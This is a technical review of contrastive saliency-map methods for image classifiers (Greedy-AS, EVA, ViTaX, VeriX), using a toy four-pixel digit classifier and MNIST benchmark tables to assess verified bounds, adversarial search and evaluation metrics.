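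The method can also mark existing ink. For a 2 with target 0, the map marks the gap on the left, which would have to close to make a 0, and the tail on the right, which a 0 lacks. For the same 2 with target 7, it marks the lower-left part, because erasing this part would leave a 7. CEM's pertinent negatives could not include the tail or the lower-left stroke, because they only add ink.

The map doesn't show whether to add or remove ink, but on MNIST the reader can usually tell, because a black pixel can only get lighter and a white one can only get darker. In a photograph, most pixels could get lighter or darker.

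These pictures support the method well, but they don't establish that filling in the marked region would produce the target class. Hsieh and colleagues say that turning on the marked pixels would make the 7 resemble a 9. The search behind the map looks for the smallest numerical change that makes the network classify the image as a 9, without ever turning those pixels on, and the changed digit might still look like a 7. They could easily have checked by filling in the region by hand and running the classifier again.

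They compare their maps with two other methods' maps on images of a 2 (with targets 0 and 7) and a 6 (with targets 4 and 2). They discuss only the 2. When the target is 0, all three methods roughly mark the gap on the left, but only Greedy-AS also marks the tail. When the target changes to 7, the LRP map hardly changes, while the Greedy-AS map changes a great deal.

The third method, from *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017), first identifies a small set of internal network features whose responses together predict each class. To explain a prediction, it takes the features that respond most strongly for the predicted class and traces each back to the pixels that activated it. On MNIST, some of these features respond to gaps. Oramas and colleagues interpret a highlighted gap in a 2 as evidence against 0, and one in a 6 as evidence against 4.

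The viewer supplies the 0 and the 4 in this case. The method chooses features because they help predict y and does not record which other class a gap rules out, so Hsieh and colleagues show the same map for both targets. Oramas and colleagues can ask about another class by using that class's features instead, as they do with photographs. For a tabby cat, the map for "jaguar" marks only the features that the two animals share. This shows what evidence for t is in the image, but not why the classifier chose y rather than t.

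The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the maps probably don't all explain the same network. Hsieh and colleagues copied the third method's maps from the earlier paper, which used its own network. The LRP map marks a blank gap, so its input images probably used a different scale from those in Hsieh and colleagues' own MNIST experiments, which code black as 0. Some of the differences between the maps may therefore come from the networks or input scales rather than the methods. Still, only one of the three methods gave clearly different maps for different targets.

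### Scores on MNIST

Hsieh and colleagues also report many measurements, usually averaged over 100 random digits and using a convolutional network with 99% test accuracy, but all of them concern untargeted maps. Their evidence for targeted maps is a few digits they chose themselves, with no score or viewer ratings. Their one study with people was about keywords in text.

They could have tested the targeted maps with their existing tools by comparing the distance to 9 when changing only the pixels marked against 9 with the distance when changing only the pixels marked against 2. In the four-pixel example, the first distance is 1/3, and changing the second set of pixels can't reach 9 at all. A similar contrast across many real digits would be much stronger evidence than a handful of pictures.

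The untargeted results for the two grades are as follows:

| Method | Area for unmarked distance (higher is better) | Area for marked distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 |
| One round of the regression | 86.37 | 83.59 |
| Greedy search, one pixel at a time | 83.57 | 171.56 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 81.31 | 173.90 |
| Leave-one-out | 76.59 | 98.82 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 |

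Meaningful perturbation learns a mask over the image, leave-one-out blackens each pixel in turn, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. If the areas are measured over percentage points, as the plots suggest, dividing them by 40 gives Greedy-AS an average distance of about 2.5 through the unmarked pixels and 2.1 through the marked ones. These distances are about what fully inking six and four blank pixels would produce, respectively.

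Testing pixels in groups accounts for most of the improvement in marked distance, since a single round of regression does almost as well as the full method. Further rounds mainly improve the unmarked distance. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a single round gives equal weight to interactions among all pixels, while later rounds concentrate on interactions with the pixels already chosen. That seems plausible, because a long unmarked distance requires the map to cover ways of reaching the target class that the first pixels chosen do not cover.

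Greedy-AS should do best in this comparison because it optimises the quantities being measured, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. The evaluation also uses PGD, the same attack used to build the maps, so the maps may benefit from PGD's particular weaknesses. A different attack or an exact solver would have made the evaluation more independent.

#### Scores that depend on the reference value

Hsieh and colleagues also evaluated Greedy-AS with two common measures that it does not optimise, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a reference value and measures how quickly support for the predicted class falls. Insertion starts with an image containing only reference values and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, so support should rise quickly.

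Both measures have the same blind spot as attribution methods that give zero to any pixel equal to the reference value. Hsieh and colleagues prove that Shapley values also have this blind spot if missing pixels are filled in with a reference value, and that averaging LRP over several references only moves the blind spot to the average of those references.

They also prove that if a pixel equals the reference, adding it to the ranked set changes neither the insertion nor the deletion score. Their slides illustrate this with a 1 that might become a 7 if a nearby black area were white.

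They therefore repeated the test with five fixed reference values, from black to white. The table shows the areas for three of the methods, with higher being better for insertion and lower for deletion:

| Reference value | Insertion: integrated gradients | Insertion: SHAP | Insertion: Greedy-AS | Deletion: integrated gradients | Deletion: SHAP | Deletion: Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
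| 0 (black) | 803 | 657 | 502 | 135 | 66 | 252 |
| 0.25 | 424 | 413 | 456 | 133 | 116 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 318 | 137 | 480 | 259 | 271 | 156 |
| 0.75 | 205 | 79 | 325 | 305 | 482 | 177 |
| 1 (white) | 207 | 90 | 314 | 372 | 648 | 224 |

With a black reference, integrated gradients has the best insertion score of the nine methods tested and SHAP has the best deletion score, while Greedy-AS ranks fourth on insertion and sixth on deletion. As the reference gets lighter, integrated gradients and SHAP fall behind, and Greedy-AS has the best insertion score at every reference value above 0. From mid-grey upwards, a method that ranks pixels by a small change that alters the class has the best deletion scores, but with a black reference it scores worse on deletion than a random ranking.

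These reversals make sense because "deleting" a pixel has a different effect in each test. With a black reference, it erases ink, so marking pixels in a blank gap doesn't raise the score. A white reference makes it draw ink in the gap, and the test doesn't involve erasing. Neither test is wrong, but neither covers missing and existing strokes equally.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the problem exists even in linear models. They prove that when the reference is zero, the rankings from integrated gradients and from gradient times pixel value get the best possible deletion score. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the ranking from the plain gradient gets the best possible score. In the four-pixel classifier, a zero reference favors a map that ranks the top bar first and the diagonal second, which is the same map that failed to explain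 why the classifier did not choose 9.

On photographs, Picard and colleagues found that the choice of reference also changed the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods. The insertion ranking changed less, but the images that produced 80% of the insertion score were very unlike real photographs. The same may be true for digits, since a grey square with a few revealed pixels looks little like an MNIST image. Greedy-AS's consistent lead on insertion is therefore useful evidence that the method isn't tied to one reference value, but weaker evidence that it reflects how the network treats real digits.

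#### Stability and running time

In another test, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on the network should change, so a lower rank correlation between the two maps is better. The correlation was 0.18 for Greedy-AS, 0.30 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for leave-one-out. SHAP did slightly better than Greedy-AS, at 0.11.

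However, a map can also differ because the method is unstable. To test this, they made small changes to an image, up to a size of 0.1, and measured what proportion of the top 20% of pixels dropped out of the map in the worst case. The proportion was 0.61 for Greedy-AS, the highest of any method except a random ranking, which scored 0.85. Integrated gradients scored 0.38. Some of the low correlation in the randomisation test may therefore reflect instability rather than a close connection to the network.

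A user who asks why a 7 is not a 9 would reasonably expect nearly the same answer for a copy of the digit that looks identical. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the network itself makes the maps unstable, since small changes to an image can alter the directions in which other classes are closest. They suggest smoothing the maps or using a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They did not measure whether targeted maps are more stable. Naming t might make the maps more stable, because the nearest class could no longer switch from 4 to 0, or less stable, because PGD has a harder search.

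Greedy-AS is also slow. It took 13.6 seconds per digit to find the top 20% of pixels, compared with 0.023 seconds for integrated gradients and 9.7 for SHAP. Each target needs its own search, so running it for all nine other digits would take about two minutes if a targeted search takes as long as an untargeted one. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) uses Greedy-AS as a baseline for a faster method that relies on proved bounds.

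## Using proved bounds to map all ten classes

Greedy-AS depends on PGD, which can fail to find a change that exists. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues avoid this search in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. Their method, EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis), calculates bounds on the class scores that are proved to hold for every image within a set distance of the original. It then marks the regions that affect those bounds most.

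Engineers developed such bounds to check networks rather than to explain them. According to Ducoffe (2025) in *Introducing DECOMON*, the property they usually check is local robustness, which means that a network shouldn't change its answer when an image changes very slightly, since people don't change theirs.

### Passing a range through a network

The simplest verified bounds come from replacing each pixel's value with a range and working out the range of every later number. Take a made-up network with two pixels, p and q, each free to take any value from 0 to 1:

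- h1 = ReLU(p − q)
- h2 = ReLU(p)
- output = h1 − h2

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since p − q lies between −1 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h2. The output would be highest with h1 at 1 and h2 at 0, so this method, called interval bound propagation, gives it an upper bound of 1.

The bound is valid but loose. h1 is 1 only when p is 1, and h2 is 0 only when p is 0, so no image can produce both values, and the output never rises above 0. The calculation doesn't account for this because it records the range of each unit but not how the unit depends on the pixels.

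Linear relaxation preserves some of that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, so h1 is at most (p − q + 1)/2. No approximation is necessary for h2, which equals p because p is never negative. Putting these together gives:

- output ≤ (p − q + 1)/2 − p = (1 − p − q)/2

The right-hand side is largest when both pixels are 0, which gives an upper bound of 1/2. This is half the interval bound but still above the true maximum.

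The line for h1 depends on the range of p − q, so linear relaxation needs a range for each ReLU's input before any lines can be drawn. Forward methods then carry the lines from the pixels to the output. Backward methods, such as CROWN, start from the output and substitute the lines layer by layer until only pixels are left. Fel and colleagues combine intervals with both forward and backward methods on MNIST. Exact methods struggled even with small networks.

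### Overlap and importance

EVA is based on a quantity called adversarial overlap. Let R be the set of all images within a fixed distance, or radius, of the original:

- overlap(R) = the largest value of (score of another class − score of y) for any image in R

Greedy-AS searches for the smallest change that switches the prediction to another class, whereas EVA fixes the size of the change and examines how far another class's score could rise above the original class's.

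Calculating the overlap exactly is impractical for most networks, so Fel and colleagues use an upper bound:

- bound(R) = the highest upper bound on any other class's score − the lower bound on the score of y

If this is 0 or less, no image in R gives another class a higher score than y. If it is above 0, another class might score higher than y on some image in R, or the bounds might just be loose.

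To find the importance of a region, EVA freezes its pixels at their original values, leaves all the others free to change, and calculates the bound again:

- importance(region) = bound(R) − bound(R with the region frozen)

A region is important if holding it fixed greatly reduces how far the scores of other classes can rise relative to y's. Because the rest of the image can still change, the result includes the region's effects in combination with other pixels. Each region's calculation is independent of the others, so a computer can run them in parallel, whereas Greedy-AS has to finish one round before starting the next.

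The guarantee covers each bound, but not the difference between them. If one bound is looser than the other, the importance can be too high or too low. The importance also doesn't prove whether changing the region alone could produce another class. ViTaX, covered in the next section, aims for that kind of proof.

Without a target, a good reason can get zero importance even when the overlap is exact. If each pixel in the four-pixel classifier can change by up to 0.5, raising the upper-left gap to 0.5 puts class 9 ahead of class 7 by 0.5, while class 2 can at best tie. Freezing the upper-left gap lowers the overlap from 0.5 to 0, so that gap has an importance of 0.5. Freezing the lower-right gap leaves the overlap at 0.5, so that gap has an importance of 0, although it is the only reason the digit is not a 2.

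### Naming a class and colouring the map

For a targeted explanation, Fel and colleagues consider only the named class:

- overlap(R, t) = the largest value of (score of t − score of y) for any image in R

With 9 as the target, the exact overlap in the four-pixel classifier is 0.5. Freezing the upper-left gap lowers it to −1, so this gap has an importance of 1.5 and the other pixels have none. With 2 as the target, freezing the lower-right gap lowers the overlap from 0 to −2, so this gap has an importance of 2 and the other pixels have none. A third class could still score higher than both t and y.

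The Greedy-AS maps didn't show whether to add or remove ink. EVA runs the calculation twice for this purpose, once allowing pixels only to get brighter and once allowing them only to get darker. The final map subtracts the second set of importances from the first. Red marks places where adding a stroke would help the target class, and blue marks places where removing one would. (The main text of the paper has the strokes as black and the appendix has them as white, presumably because the figures show the digits with inverted colours.)

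The main example is a 4 with 9 as the target, where a reader would hope to see red across the open top. The appendix has a larger grid with a different digit in each row and a column for each of the ten classes, so each row shows how one digit's map changes from class to class. One calculation can bound all ten scores, so the extra columns should add little computation, unlike with Greedy-AS.

Only nine of the ten columns in each row can be targeted explanations. The remaining column is for the digit's own class, where the formula would compare a score with itself. The exact overlap would then be 0 whichever region was frozen, so the map should be blank. If Fel and colleagues used the same formula for this column, any colour in it would come from loose bounds, so the column would be a useful check on the rest of the row.

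### What happens to strokes that both classes share

In the two-pixel network, the interval bound was loose because it let p be 1 and 0 at the same time. The same thing can happen when a method bounds the scores of t and y separately. Take the four-pixel 7 with target 9, and again let each pixel change by up to 0.5, even if that makes it darker than black or brighter than white. The bounds are:

- highest score for 9 = 2 + 0.5 × (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 5
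- lowest score for 7 = 3 − 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5

Their difference is 4.5, compared with a true overlap of 0.5. To get the highest score for 9, the calculation brightens the top bar to 1.5, and to get the lowest score for 7, it darkens the same bar to 0.5. Freezing each pixel in turn gives these importances:

| Pixel | Each score bounded separately | Difference bounded directly |
|---|---|---|
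| a (upper-left gap) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b (top bar) | 2.0 | 0 |
| c (lower-right gap) | 1.0 | 0 |
| d (diagonal) | 1.0 | 0 |

Bounding the two scores separately ranks the top bar first, even though it adds the same amount to the scores of 9 and 7. When the target is 2, the top bar ties for first with the lower-right gap. Bounding the difference between the scores directly avoids this, because the top bar's contributions cancel before the worst case is computed.

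It is unclear which version produced the targeted maps. The paper's formula for untargeted maps bounds each score separately. For targeted maps, Fel and colleagues define the exact overlap but give no formula for its upper bound. Their appendix explains only the split into brightening and darkening. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), repeats the definition.

EVA's bounds come from the software library decomon. Airbus' *decomon package* documents a function that takes a source class and a target class and returns an upper bound on the target's lead. Airbus' *Source code for decomon.metrics.loss* has a related calculation with three settings. With intervals alone, the code subtracts separately bounded scores. With linear relaxation, it subtracts one score's line from the other's and finds the largest value of the result. The hybrid setting does both and takes the smaller answer.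 A better bound is therefore easy to get with the current version of the library, but this doesn't show that EVA's maps used one.

Subtracting the lines gives the exact answer in the four-pixel classifier, but may not give it in a real network. Suppose the scores of 7 and 9 both include h1 from the two-pixel network, with a weight of 1. Then h1 cancels out of the margin. But the bound uses the upper line for h1 in the score of 9 and the lower line in the score of 7, and the gap between those lines can be as large as 1. To keep that gap out of the bound, the method has to combine the two scores into a single output before drawing any lines.

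#### The colouring may repair the map

Separating brightening from darkening helps here, even with separate bounds. In the four-pixel classifier with target 9, the upper-left gap has an importance of 1.5 when pixels can only get brighter and 0 when they can only get darker. The top bar has an importance of 1 in both cases. Subtracting the darkening values from the brightening values leaves 1.5 for the gap and 0 for the bar. The other two pixels also cancel, so the final map is correct.

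This works for any classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels. Each pixel's final value is then the radius times the difference between its weights for t and y, which is the plain gradient of the margin multiplied by a constant. In a deep network, brightening and darkening push different units past the point where ReLU switches on, so the errors in the two calculations may differ. One would have to measure how much of a shared stroke remains in the map.

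The cancellation also depends on letting pixels take impossible values. If pixels have to stay between black and white, the top bar can only get darker and the gaps can only get brighter. With separate bounds, the top bar then gets a final value of −1, so the map would wrongly mark it for erasing to make a 9. The lower-right gap gets +0.5, so the map would also mark it as a place to draw a foot.

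Allowing impossible values, as the paper's definition does, causes a different error. Suppose the four-pixel classifier also has the fifth pixel, for a crossbar, which adds 0.5 to the score for 7, but the writer left the crossbar out. With target 9, the blank crossbar pixel gets −0.25, so the map would show it in blue although there is no ink to remove. Restricting the pixels to possible values and bounding the difference directly would fix both problems.

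### Scores on MNIST

Fel and colleagues tested EVA on 500 MNIST digits, using a fully connected five-layer network with a test accuracy above 98%. They divided each image into a 12 by 12 grid and froze one cell at a time. The cells are only two or three pixels wide, so the maps are fairly detailed. The radius was 0.5, measured as the largest change to any one pixel.

That is a very large radius if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they seem to here. Every pixel can then reach mid-grey, so the range around every MNIST digit includes the same plain grey square. The network assigns this square to a single class, so no bound could prove that the prediction for a digit of any other class stays the same throughout the range. In these experiments, the bounds help to rank the cells, but for most digits they can't prove that the class won't change.

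The table compares several versions of EVA with three other methods. Fel and colleagues measured deletion and insertion with random reference values, as Hsieh and colleagues did. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance of a random fifth of the pixels and the drop in the class's probability when random values replace those pixels. Robustness is the marked distance used to grade Greedy-AS.

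| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, all three kinds of bound | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| EVA, backward bounds only | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| EVA, forward bounds only | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| EVA, intervals only | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| EVA, random samples instead of bounds | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |
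| Size of the gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.615 | 0.108 | 0.074 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 |

With all three kinds of bound, EVA had the best deletion, insertion and fidelity scores of the methods tested. Greedy-AS did better on robustness, which Fel and colleagues attribute to the method and the test both using PGD. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version of EVA with random samples doesn't use PGD and also beat the verified version on robustness. The differences in robustness are small, though.

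EVA was also much faster, taking 1.29 seconds for the whole set of digits compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS. This version of Greedy-AS did less computation than the one Hsieh and colleagues used, drawing 1,000 random subsets per round instead of 5,000 and adding 10% of the pixels at a time instead of 5%. The full version would have been slower, but it might also have scored better.

The version with random samples shows how much the bounds contribute. It estimates the overlap as the largest value found among randomly changed images, with no guarantee. Its deletion score was close to that of the verified version, so much of EVA's advantage on that measure seems to come from freezing regions rather than from the proved bounds. But the bounds improved insertion and fidelity, and they reduced the time from 14.4 seconds to 1.29 seconds.

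#### Do tighter bounds make better maps?

Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds lead to better explanations. They measured tightness by the average bound on the overlap. The true overlap is the same in every case, so a lower average means a tighter bound. The average was 4.58 for intervals, 2.66 for forward bounds, 2.36 for backward bounds and 1.55 for all three together. The combination had the tightest bounds and the best scores, and backward bounds were second in both.

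Forward bounds don't fit the pattern: they were much tighter than intervals but scored slightly worse on all four measures, possibly because a region's importance depends on how much the bound changes when the region is frozen. If a method overestimates the bounds before and after freezing by the same amount, the error cancels. A tighter method can therefore rank regions less accurately if its error varies from region to region.

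The gradient takes a single calculation and gives no proved bounds, but it beat each kind of bound used alone on insertion, fidelity and robustness. Only the combination of bounds beat the gradient on all four measures, so EVA's success on MNIST depends on a network small enough for the bounds that take the most computation.

The averages look low for such a large radius. If the 784 weights leading into one first-layer unit have an average size of 0.04, letting every pixel change by 0.5 can shift that unit's input by almost 16 in either direction. Four more layers would normally widen the range much further, so the reported averages may be on a different scale from the raw class scores.

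#### What the proofs add

The appendix includes a proof that EVA ranks the right pixels first if there is exactly one smallest adversarial perturbation and the radius equals its size. Every pixel that this perturbation changes then gets a positive importance, and every other pixel gets 0. But the proof uses the exact overlap, not the upper bound that EVA calculates. With separate bounds, a stroke shared by both classes can still rank first, as the top bar did. The experiments also measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel, and the smallest perturbation on that measure usually changes nearly every pixel.

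Another proof concerns stability, a weakness of Greedy-AS. If two images are a distance r apart, their importances differ by at most 4L(ε + r), where ε is the radius used by EVA and L limits how steeply the network's output can change. As r falls to 0, this bound falls only to 4Lε, so it doesn't show that two almost identical 7s get almost identical maps.

None of the scores or proofs tests the targeted maps. Fel and colleagues call them "easily understandable by humans" and suggest that they could help meet European rules on explaining automated decisions, but report no study with viewers and no measurement of how the maps change with the target. Nor do they report adding a red stroke or erasing a blue one to see whether the target class's score rises. The evidence for the targeted maps consists of the 4 and the other digits shown in the figures.

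### Larger networks

The most accurate bounds already required too much computation for CIFAR-10, so Fel and colleagues used intervals and forward bounds on a network with 75% accuracy. EVA still did better than its sampled version on deletion and insertion, but the sampled version had higher fidelity (0.397 vs. 0.352).

For ImageNet, the method combines sampling with calculated bounds. It changes a photograph at random many times and records the lowest and highest value of each of the 4,096 units in the second-to-last layer of VGG-16. It then calculates bounds for the rest of the network as if these were the true limits. The guarantee no longer applies, because an image that the sampling missed could push a unit outside its recorded range. The ranges also include combinations of values that no photograph in the set would produce, so the result can be too low or too high.

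On 100 photographs, the hybrid had the best insertion score of the 11 methods and came second to Greedy-AS on robustness. It took about a minute per photograph, compared with half an hour for Greedy-AS. Several simpler methods did better than the hybrid on deletion, including the gradient, which took 0.36 seconds for all 100 photographs.

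## Proving that the marked pixels cannot produce the target class

ViTaX (Verified and Targeted Explanations) proves what can happen when only the marked pixels change, which EVA does not. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues designed it for systems in which some mistakes are much worse than others (*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, 2026). In their main example, a network correctly classifies a stop sign. The easiest class to reach from this image is "no passing", which they consider a low risk. Misreading the sign as a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous, but a method that considers only the nearest class would not examine that mistake.

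In ViTaX, the user specifies a dangerous class t. ViTaX then uses verified bounds to prove that t will still score lower than the predicted class y even if all the marked pixels change by up to a set amount, in any direction. This "even if" statement is called a semifactual.

### How ViTaX chooses the pixels

The user supplies an image, a target class and a radius, which in the examples here is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. ViTaX then works as follows:

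1. Calculate the gradient of the score of t, and rank the pixels by the size of their gradient, ignoring its sign.
2. Take a group of pixels from the top of the ranking. Let them all change by up to the radius while the other pixels stay fixed.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the score of y and an upper bound on the score of t. If the bound for y is higher, the group passes.
4. Try a longer group after a pass and a shorter one after a failure, halving the remaining options each time. Mark the longest group that passes.

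An image with 784 pixels needs only about ten checks because of the halving. The halving works because freeing an extra pixel can only widen the range of possible scores, so if one group fails, every longer group should fail too.

The checks use NNV, a verification tool that passes a whole set of images through the network at once. NNV's *Verification Methods* describes an exact option and an approximate one. The exact option splits the set wherever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of such ReLUs. The approximate option keeps a single set that is slightly too large, so it can fail to certify a safe group, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

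Take the four-pixel 7 with 9 as the target. The gradient of the score for 9 has size 2 at the upper-left gap (a) and the top bar (b), and size 1 at the lower-right gap (c) and the diagonal (d). Breaking ties alphabetically gives the ranking a, b, c, d. These are the results for a radius of 0.1, again letting pixels go slightly darker than black or brighter than white:

| Pixels free to change | Lowest score for 7 | Highest score for 9 | Passes? |
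|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.9 | 2.2 | Yes |
| a, b | 2.7 | 2.4 | Yes |
| a, b, c | 2.6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| a, b, c, d | 2.5 | 2.6 | No |

ViTaX would therefore mark a, b and c, although all four pixels can safely change together. The lead of 7 over 9 is 1 − 3a, which can't fall below 0.7 when a changes by at most 0.1. The last check fails because ViTaX bounds the two scores separately. EVA can have the same problem with strokes shared by both classes.

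An exact solver doesn't help, because the bounds in the table are already exact for each score. The problem comes from ViTaX's definition of a safe group, which reduces the solver's output to one range per class and so discards the relationship between the scores. This looks easy to avoid, because NNV can also check a condition that involves several scores, such as "9 scores at least as high as 7".

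Fixing it would create a different problem. With the better check, the whole four-pixel image would pass at any radius below 1/3, so the map would mark every pixel. At 1/3 or above, the map would mark nothing, because the upper-left gap comes first in the ranking and fails by itself, so no group would pass.

### What the marked pixels mean

The proof affects only how many pixels ViTaX marks. ViTaX ranks the pixels solely by the gradient of the score for the target class t, so the result is an ordinary gradient map with a proved cut-off.

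That gradient does not take the score of y into account, so a stroke that adds equally to both scores can rank as high as the feature that separates them, as the top bar does in the four-pixel example. At a radius of 0.2, only one pixel passes. With the ranking above, it is the upper-left gap, which is correct, but it would have been the top bar if the tie had been broken the other way. Ranking the pixels by the gradient of the margin would remove the tie, because the gap would get −3 and every other pixel 0.

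ViTaX also marks more pixels, making the map less specific, when the classifier rules out the target class more securely. For example, class 2 starts further behind 7 than class 9 does. With 2 as the target and a radius of 0.1, the score for 7 can't fall below 2.5 and the score for 2 can't rise above 1.7, even when all four pixels change. ViTaX would therefore mark the whole image.

The averages for MNIST fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues report the average proportion of the image that ViTaX marks for every pair of digits. For a 7, it is 11.5% when the target is 9, 14.6% when the target is 2, and 24.4% when the target is 6. For a 4 with target 9, another pair of similar-looking digits, it is 9.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest using these proportions to study how robust a network's decisions are, which seems a better use than judging explanations.

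However, they treat a smaller marked set as a better explanation, and their abstract calls the result the "minimal feature subset" most sensitive to the change from y to t. But their theorem is about the largest group from the top of the ranking that passes. The smallest set with the certified property is the empty set, since changing no pixels leaves y ahead of t.

Size can still be informative if the image, target, radius and solver stay the same. A ranking that puts the most influential pixels first will use up the margin sooner, so fewer pixels will pass. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient ranking gave smaller sets than integrated gradients or a random order. But with separate bounds, the wrong ranking can score better here too. In the four-pixel example at a radius of 0.3, the upper-left gap passes if it comes first. If the top bar comes first, nothing passes, and the empty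 map gets the best possible size score.

A less precise solver also marks fewer pixels. On a network with 15 hidden units, the exact solver marked 129.7 pixels on average, the approximate one 111.5, and the loosest version 109.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximation may force the search to find a more critical set. A simpler explanation is that the less precise solvers failed to certify the last 20 or so pixels.

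The certificate also doesn't stop a third class from overtaking both y and t. Wang and colleagues describe an optional rule that prevents this by requiring the upper bound for t to be higher than the upper bound for every remaining class. Since y is already above t, it must then be above them all. But the rule can only succeed when t is the strongest rival, and ViTaX was meant for asking about classes that aren't. For the four-pixel 7 with target 2, the rule would reject every group at a radius of 0.1, because the upper bound for 9 stays above the upper bound for 2. The main experiments don't use the rule. Requiring y's lower bound to exceed the upper bound of every other class would be simpler, and would work whichever target the user names.

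### Marking the pixels that must stay fixed

Hsieh and colleagues graded both the marked and the unmarked pixels of a map. ViTaX proves that changing the marked pixels within the radius can't produce the target class t, but it proves nothing about the unmarked ones. The earlier *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) marks pixels such that, if they stay fixed, no change to the unmarked pixels within the radius can alter the predicted class.

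VeriX tests one pixel at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. It uses a solver to check whether changing this pixel together with all the pixels already cleared could change the class. If not, VeriX clears the pixel too. Otherwise it marks the pixel, and the solver returns an altered image with a different class as evidence.

To decide the order in which to test pixels, VeriX inverts each pixel's value, so that black becomes white, and measures the drop in the score of y. Inversion also works for pixels that are already black, which a black reference value would leave unchanged. Testing the pixels in this order instead of a random one reduced the average marked set from 294 pixels to 181.

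On a fully connected MNIST network, VeriX marks many blank pixels. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network checking that strokes are missing. For an image of a 1, they coloured marked pixels according to whether the network classified the corresponding altered image as an 8, 5 or 2. This comes close to a targeted explanation, but the user doesn't choose the classes. The solver returns whichever altered image it finds, so a pixel coloured for 8 might also help produce a 5.

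VeriX could target a class t if its solver checked only whether t can overtake the predicted class y. In the four-pixel classifier with a radius of 0.6, this version would mark only the upper-left gap for 9 and only the lower-right gap for 2, while the original would mark both gaps. The certificate for 9 would be that, as long as the upper-left gap stays blank, no change of up to 0.6 to the other pixels can put 9 ahead of 7. This answers "why not a 9?" better than ViTaX's certificate does, because the marked pixel is the one that prevents the classifier from choosing 9. The targeted version would still need a separate check for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

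VeriX belongs to a wider family of formal explanations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define the two main kinds:

- An **abductive explanation** is a set of features that guarantees the predicted class if they stay the same, whatever happens to the others.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a set of features that can change the predicted class if they take other values while the rest stay the same.

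Both must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from the set makes the property fail. VeriX produces abductive explanations with a limit on how far the other pixels can change.

If the pixels of the four-pixel 7 can take any value from 0 to 1, the abductive explanation contains both gaps, and each gap by itself is a contrastive explanation. In general, an abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it included none of the features from one of them, those features could all vary, and varying them could change the class.

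Despite its name, a formal contrastive explanation doesn't specify an alternative class; any class other than y will do. Adding a target would again change the definition only slightly. Only the upper-left gap would remain if the altered image had to be a 9, and only the lower-right one if it had to be a 2. But such a set of pixels guarantees only that some combination of values produces the target class, and on a real network that combination could be an adversarial perturbation.

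Canizales and colleagues note that these methods also work poorly on large networks and produce sets of pixels that often mean little to people. They use named concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of pixels, and erase these concepts from the network's internal representation of a photograph. Their guarantees therefore cover combinations of erased concepts, not changes to the image itself. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) still uses pixels and presents a successor to VeriX that produces smaller sets in less time.

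### Results on MNIST

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on 100 correctly classified images, using a fully connected network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Their main measure, fidelity, changes the marked pixels within the radius in the worst direction for t:

- fidelity = (rise in the score of t − total amount by which other classes exceed t) / original score of y

The "other classes" here exclude y. Besides VeriX, the comparison includes TSA, which uses an adversarial search to raise the score of t as far as possible without changing the class. Prototype finds an existing image of class y that scores close to t, then marks how it differs from the original. Wang and colleagues adapted LIME and a related method, Anchors, to find small sets of pixels that usually preserve the class when the other pixels change at random.

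| Method | Fidelity (higher is better) | Pixels marked | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX | 0.56 | 121 | 11.9 |
| TSA | 0.52 | 514 | 0.01 |
| VeriX | 0.16 | 472 | 700 |
| Prototype | 0.15 | 214 | Under 0.01 |
| Anchors, adapted | 0.11 | 42 | 4.1 |
| LIME, adapted | 0.09 | 44 | 3.4 |

ViTaX is faster than VeriX because it needs about ten solver checks instead of 784. The difference in the number of marked pixels is much less meaningful, because VeriX marks pixels that must stay fixed, which increase in number as the radius grows, whereas ViTaX marks pixels that can safely change, which decrease. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, with a radius of 5% of the pixel range, VeriX marked 181 pixels and took 175 seconds.

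Fidelity also favours ViTaX. It measures how much the marked pixels can raise the score of t, and ViTaX chooses the pixels with the steepest gradient for that score, while VeriX chooses pixels without using t. VeriX's low fidelity is still surprising, because the worst changes to 472 pixels would normally raise t's score more than the worst changes to 121. The penalty for other classes may be part of the reason.

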